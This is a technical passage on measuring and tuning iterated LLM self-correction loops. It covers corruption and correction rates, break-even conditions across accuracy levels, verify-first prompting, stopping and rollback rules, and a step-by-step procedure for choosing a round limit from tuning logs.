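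The verifier's behavior can also change if it sees its earlier verdicts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that showing a completed check and repair of another problem lowered false alarms in three models, and a loop's history contains many such exchanges. Seeing its own verdicts on the same problem could have a larger or smaller effect on a model. Starting a new conversation for each verdict removes this influence, but it doesn't make the remaining errors easier to catch.

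### Do measurements of successive steps combine?

Reitich tested the chain's central assumption that two answers with the same current status will behave alike, whatever their history. Mistral first solved a problem alone, then solved it again after reading Llama 3.2's solution. Qwen 2.5 then checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Reitich multiplied the transition probabilities of the two steps and compared the product with the transitions measured directly from first answer to last.

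On three sets of 600 problems, the average gaps between the two were 0.023, 0.059 and 0.048. The current status was therefore a good summary on average, but the largest gap in any group of problems was 0.131 (13 percentage points).

Predictions were less accurate on new problems. When Reitich used step rates from two sets to predict the direct measurement on the third, the average gaps rose to between 0.10 and 0.17. Small samples probably explain much of the increase, because the gaps fell to between 0.02 and 0.03 when Reitich gave less weight to the starting status with fewer problems. Differences between problems also mattered. In one of these tests, the final accuracy predicted from average rates was off by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations, compared with 1.7 points when the rates were measured separately for that group.

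Reitich's experiment combined two different operations, so it doesn't show how far the same check drifts when repeated. But an engineer can apply the same test to any log with at least two rounds. The test takes the answers that are wrong after round one and compares those that were wrong from the start with those that round one changed from right to wrong. If round two corrects one group much more often than the other, a single correction rate isn't enough to describe both.

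### A boundary at half a percent?

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng use the same chain to decide whether to run another round. They treat self-correction as a control loop in which one model is both the controller and the system it controls. They apply the break-even condition to the current accuracy, *p*, and run another round only if *c*/*g* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*).

They tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and report a sharp boundary at a corruption rate of about 0.5%. Self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. GPT-5 lost 1.8 points, and four other models also lost accuracy. (These add up to eight models, so one of the counts in the abstract must be wrong.)

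The paper's rule also depends on accuracy and the correction rate, so it can't give a fixed boundary. This table shows the highest corruption rate at which a round breaks even.

| Accuracy before the round | If *c* is 5% | If *c* is 20% | If *c* is 35% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

A boundary near 0.5% fits accurate models that correct few of their errors. It doesn't fit GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gained 2.7 points on GSM8K despite a corruption rate of 4.4% in the tests by Yang and colleagues. *BiVerify* (2026), which checks mathematical solutions forwards and backwards, is a more extreme exception. It corrected 261 answers and spoiled 22, raising accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. Those figures imply about 1,190 problems and a corruption rate of around 4%.

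A model that changes less than 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones can't lose more than half a percentage point of accuracy in a round, even if it corrects nothing. Whether a higher rate lowers accuracy depends on how many wrong answers are left and how many of them the model can correct.

Rates this small are also hard to measure. An earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's corruption rate at about 0.2%. If that came from 1 corrupted answer among 500 right ones, the 95% interval would run from 0.04% to 1.1%, which includes the 0.5% boundary. With a measured rate of 0.2%, it takes about 2,100 right answers to show that the true rate is below 0.5%.

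#### The verify-first prompt

Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2 (McNemar's test, *p* < 0.0001). The prompt made little difference to models already below the boundary.

The size of the original loss shows why the number of rounds matters. A corruption rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in one round. At that rate, a loss of 6.2 points takes at least four rounds, even if the model fixes no wrong answers.

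The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can prevent this damage, but weak evidence that the model became a better checker. Keeping every first answer would have recovered 6.2 of the 6.4 points, so the model may mostly have stopped changing its answers. With no regressions, the remaining gain of 0.2 points means that the new prompt corrected only about one answer in every 500 problems.

Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can suppress corruption, but that real gains need a higher correction rate, which plausibly requires training. Changing the procedure around the model can also raise the correction rate. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, the proposed method corrected 38.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's wrong answers, while four other methods corrected between 3.8% and 13.1% with the same model. Training can also help mainly by lowering corruption, as Yang and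 colleagues' training did on two of three tasks.

Liu and Meng also tried a stopping rule based on adaptive self-consistency, which samples several answers and stops when they agree well enough. The rule halted the harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered the score by 3.8 points, so a team would do better to skip revision.

### Logging, stopping and rolling back

With repeated rounds, the paired log needs one row per item per round, including what the verifier and reviser could see of earlier rounds. The total number of corrections isn't enough, because answers can change back. In *BiVerify*, 288 wrong answers became right at least once, but a before-and-after table would show only the 261 that ended right. The other 27 ended wrong, and 13 of the 261 had become wrong again before they ended right.

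In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) built a GPT-4 system with explicit rules for when to end the self-correction loop. It gives each answer an error score from 0 to 1, based on the model's stated confidence, a check of each reasoning step and the agreement between five sampled solutions.

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The score changes by less than 0.05 | stop and return the latest answer |
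| The answer returns to the one from two rounds earlier | stop and return the version with the lowest error score |
| The score rises by more than 0.1 | restore the previous version |
| Three rounds have passed | stop |

Accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. Removing the rollback rule lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.1%, a difference of about 12 of the 440 tasks. GPT-4 wrote those tasks and planted errors in most of them, so the best limit for natural errors may differ. The "stop" rule also counts a score as stable even if it stays equally bad.

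The following procedure uses measured correctness to choose the rules, then applies them without an answer key:

1. Run the loop on a tuning set for more rounds than seem useful, say five, and save every version. Use the same conversation history and the same rule for ending on a pass as the real system.
2. Calculate the four rates separately for each round, using only the items that enter it. The samples shrink quickly. In the running example, only 118 wrong answers enter the second round when a pass ends the loop, so a correction rate of 35% has an interval of 27% to 44%. About 50 enter the third, and the interval widens to roughly 22% to 48%.
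3. Write each item's history as a string, such as WRW for an answer that was wrong, then right, then wrong again. Count the items that change status more than once. If there are many, read some of them to see whether the verifier contradicts itself or the reviser is guessing.
4. Add up the net value of the rounds and choose the limit with the highest total, where λ is again the number of repairs that one regression costs:

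```
total[0] = 0
for t = 1 to 5:
    repairs     = items that enter round t wrong and leave it right
    regressions = items that enter round t right and leave it wrong
    total[t] = total[t-1] + repairs - λ * regressions - cost[t]
round_limit = the t with the highest total
```

5. Stop where no further set of rounds has a positive expected value. A single bad round doesn't settle this when a pass ends the loop. In the calculation that started at 90%, the first round lost 19 answers per 1,000 and the second gained 24. If no total is above zero, the limit is zero rounds.
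6. Keep the first answer, and decide from the tuning log what to return when the limit arrives without a pass. After one round at 80% initial accuracy, 120 of the 260 flagged first answers are right and so are 142 of the revised ones, so restoring the first answers would lose 22. At 90%, restoring them would save 19.
7. End the loop early when the reviser returns an answer that it has already given. A fresh attempt without the failed answer may be more useful than another critique, and the log can show which works better.
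8. Test the frozen limit and rollback rule on new questions, and compare the result with keeping every first answer and with running a single round.
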